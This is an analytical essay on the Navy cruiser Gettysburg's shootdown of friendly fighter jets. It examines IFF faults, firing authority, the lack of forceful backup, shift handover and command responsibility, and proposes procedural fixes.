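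Gettysburg's crew also lacked information about the strikes. The cruiser had not taken part in planning them, and its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. According to Shukla, the slides left out the plan for the patrol fighters and the distances at which responsibility would pass between the ship and the fighters. Commanders then assigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. An accurate list of friendly flights is especially important when a crew's IFF is failing, and Gettysburg's list was incomplete before the first missile arrived.

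Until a unit receives an acknowledgement, it should also assume that its message has not arrived and that nobody has approved anything. Silence from a headquarters, like silence from a transponder, may simply mean that a link is broken. By Iran's disputed account, the operator who shot down Flight 752 fired after hearing nothing back from his coordination centre.

### Tightening the conditions for firing

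During an air attack, ships may have orders to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly", according to Eyer. He describes a valid Mode 5 IFF reply as the last check before firing, and says Gettysburg's missile system would not fire at an aircraft that gave one. When IFF fails, friendly aircraft can no longer prove that they are friendly, and the system no longer blocks the shot.

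The strike group operated under "command by negation", in which a ship's captain may act unless a superior stops him. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, argues that this suits a force whose sensors and networks all work. He thinks commanders should have imposed tighter control, given the known faults in IFF and the data links.

Requiring approval for every shot is risky because the superior may be slow to answer. The officer running the watch for the strike group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. If Gettysburg had needed his approval, such a delay would have prevented both shots at the Super Hornets. But a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 75 kilometres in five minutes, so the same delay could also have let a real missile through. The danger was real, since the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times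 since October 2023.

Commanders could require approval to fire only where friendly aircraft are most likely to be. For example, while jets are landing, a cruiser with faulty IFF would need the carrier's agreement to fire at anything on the approach path, but could fire elsewhere without it. The carrier would have to keep one person ready to answer within seconds. The cruiser would also need a rule for when nobody answers, such as firing only at a contact whose speed and height fit a missile better than a landing jet.

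An enemy who learned this rule could send missiles along the approach path, so the restriction should end when the last aircraft lands, and the crew should still check what each contact is doing. Many anti-ship missiles fly close to the water. A contact descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots near a carrier recovering aircraft fit a landing jet at least as well as a missile, if the cruiser's display showed its height and speed correctly.

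Restrictions imposed after a shootdown also limit what a force can do. The Gettysburg incident led to a sharp reduction in flight operations and more restrictive missile-defence procedures, according to Shukla. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, an order that took firing authority away from the batteries effectively removed them from combat. If a unit knows beforehand which restriction goes with which fault, it can lift the restriction once the fault is gone.

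### Asking an independent source

The carrier's approach controllers were in contact with the first jet and did not depend on Gettysburg's equipment, so a call asking whether the carrier had aircraft at that position could have confirmed that the jet was friendly. Investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" indicated that the jets were friendly.

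Gettysburg detected the tracks at 23:23 UTC and fired about two minutes later. That is enough time for a radio call if the operator knows whom to ask and that person is listening, but probably not if the crew first has to work out that IFF is faulty, find the right circuit and explain the question to someone it rarely works with.

Gettysburg and the carrier had little practice together. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). An earlier group exercise had lasted two days instead of the planned ten because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. Such exercises would have let the two crews practise the calls they needed that night.

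A backup can also fail at the same time as the equipment it is meant to replace. The radar aircraft was an obvious backup for the unreliable IFF, but its radar had problems too. Before relying on a second source, the crew should check whether it is working now and whether it observed the contact.

Even correct information may not reach the person who decides. Eyer writes that one Gettysburg operator identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and that the report got stuck in the computer. He also describes someone on the carrier who said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act. Neither account is confirmed, but both fit the Navy's finding that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", its term for speaking up about a mistake and persisting until someone responds. The shout of "abort" that saved the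 third fighter is an example of successful forceful backup.

A fighter pilot can sometimes check an aircraft's identity by flying close enough to see it, which a ship's crew cannot do at night. This matters for the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. US Central Command initially blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a ground-based missile battery and an automated label. But the next day, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory.

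A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply should next identify the aircraft by eye. Because all six airmen survived, he inferred that a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead had hit each jet from behind, but this was a guess from limited facts. The military was still investigating, and the early reports did not establish what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or what his instruments showed. Unless an investigation finds that software mislabelled the F-15Es, the case is evidence of friendly fire but not of automated misclassification.

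### Stopping an engagement

The last chance to correct a wrong label comes after the order to fire. At 23:25 UTC, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the crew had reported a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times.

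Five minutes is more than three times the longer estimate of the gap between the two shots. An order after 30 seconds might have prevented the second launch, even if too late to save the first jet. Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Under command by negation, a superior who says nothing has in effect agreed, so his staff must be ready to intervene at once.

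The Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", can save time only if people are willing to use it before they are certain. Investigators found that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, according to TWZ. One remedy would be to let anyone in the group use the word and require every ship to hold fire on the named track until someone has checked it. False calls would sometimes delay a shot at a real missile, but ships could still fire at other tracks, and a time limit on the pause would keep the delay short.

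Gettysburg's own helicopter was also in danger. It was approaching the deck when the first missile launched, and nobody had told its crew about the engagement. The flash disrupted the crew's night-vision goggles, and the helicopter was still close by when the second missile launched. If the team had warned everyone nearby before firing, one more person might have had a chance to ask what the target was.

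### Passing the fault on at shift change

The outgoing shift had watched IFF fail all evening. As the jets returned, a new shift was taking over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew runs the ship's sensors and weapons. The Washington Times reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

An intermittent fault is easy to miss at handover because the equipment may be working at that moment, and the outgoing operator can truthfully say so of IFF. If failures occur at random about once an hour, as they had that evening, the chance of another within the next hour is 63 per cent (1 − e⁻¹). The new operator therefore needs to know about recent failures as well as the equipment's current state.

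A useful handover for Gettysburg would have covered at least these points:

- IFF has failed five times in five hours, and the last reset was at a stated time.
- Silence does not count as evidence until further notice.
- Link 16 was down for three hours, and some friendly aircraft may still not appear correctly.
- Radar coverage is reduced while the helicopter lands, so returning jets may appear as new tracks.
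- Patrol fighters and tankers have not landed yet, with a list of those still flying.
- The strike group has or has not acknowledged the warning about IFF.

The person taking over should repeat the restrictions on firing aloud and query a known friendly aircraft before accepting the watch. This would take perhaps a minute. A written list of faults helps if someone forgets, but the crew has to cross out repaired faults, or later shifts will learn to ignore the list.

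The timing of the shift change is harder to solve. Delaying it until every jet had landed would have kept the people with the most knowledge at their consoles, but it would also have made tired people stay longer. WVTF reports that some sailors had already been on duty for more than nine hours. A crew could instead change one position at a time, starting with those that have little to do with returning aircraft, so that someone who knows about the fault is always in the room. Even this may have to wait during a missile attack.

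Tracks labeled while IFF was faulty can keep those labels after it is repaired and reset, so the crew should query them again. When the crew lifts the warning, it should tell the other ships and restore the normal firing rules at the same time. Otherwise one unit may again treat a missing IFF reply as evidence while another still ignores it.

### Responsibility and repairs

Investigators held Gettysburg's captain responsible. They concluded that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. But they acknowledged that he had low awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that some of the earlier decisions that limited him were beyond his control.

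These findings are compatible. Faulty IFF explains why the jets appeared as unknown, but an unknown contact is not necessarily hostile, and the captain could have looked for other evidence. But "available" is a demanding standard, because it can include information that someone else in the room or on another ship had but nobody gave him in the two minutes before he fired. The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what he had seen or heard.

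Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, but also lists the IFF malfunction and the radar aircraft's trouble among the causes of the misidentification. Its second statement better matches the passages of the investigation that other outlets quote. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* reports that investigators mainly faulted poorly trained sailors who relied too much on technology with known problems, which attributes the error to the interaction between people and equipment.

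Responsibility also extended above the ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, commander of US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. An IFF fault, a new shift or a two-day exercise might each look acceptable to the officer in charge of it. Someone has to consider them together and decide whether to restrict the ship's freedom to fire.

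The Navy has since spent $55 million correcting problems in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability problem found on Gettysburg was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, so other crews may have faced the same fault without knowing it. The officer said that the Navy had worked to fix the software and was still reducing its backlog of such problems.

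Eyer claims that the Navy's engineers delivered the software with faults they did not disclose to the ship, and that they had known about one of them since 2021. If this is true, the crew was trying to diagnose in combat faults that people ashore already knew about. With every software version, the Navy could send each ship a list of known faults that describes, in terms operators can use, what the screen will show, which labels to doubt, and how to check them. Most entries would be trivial, so the few that affect firing decisions would have to come first.
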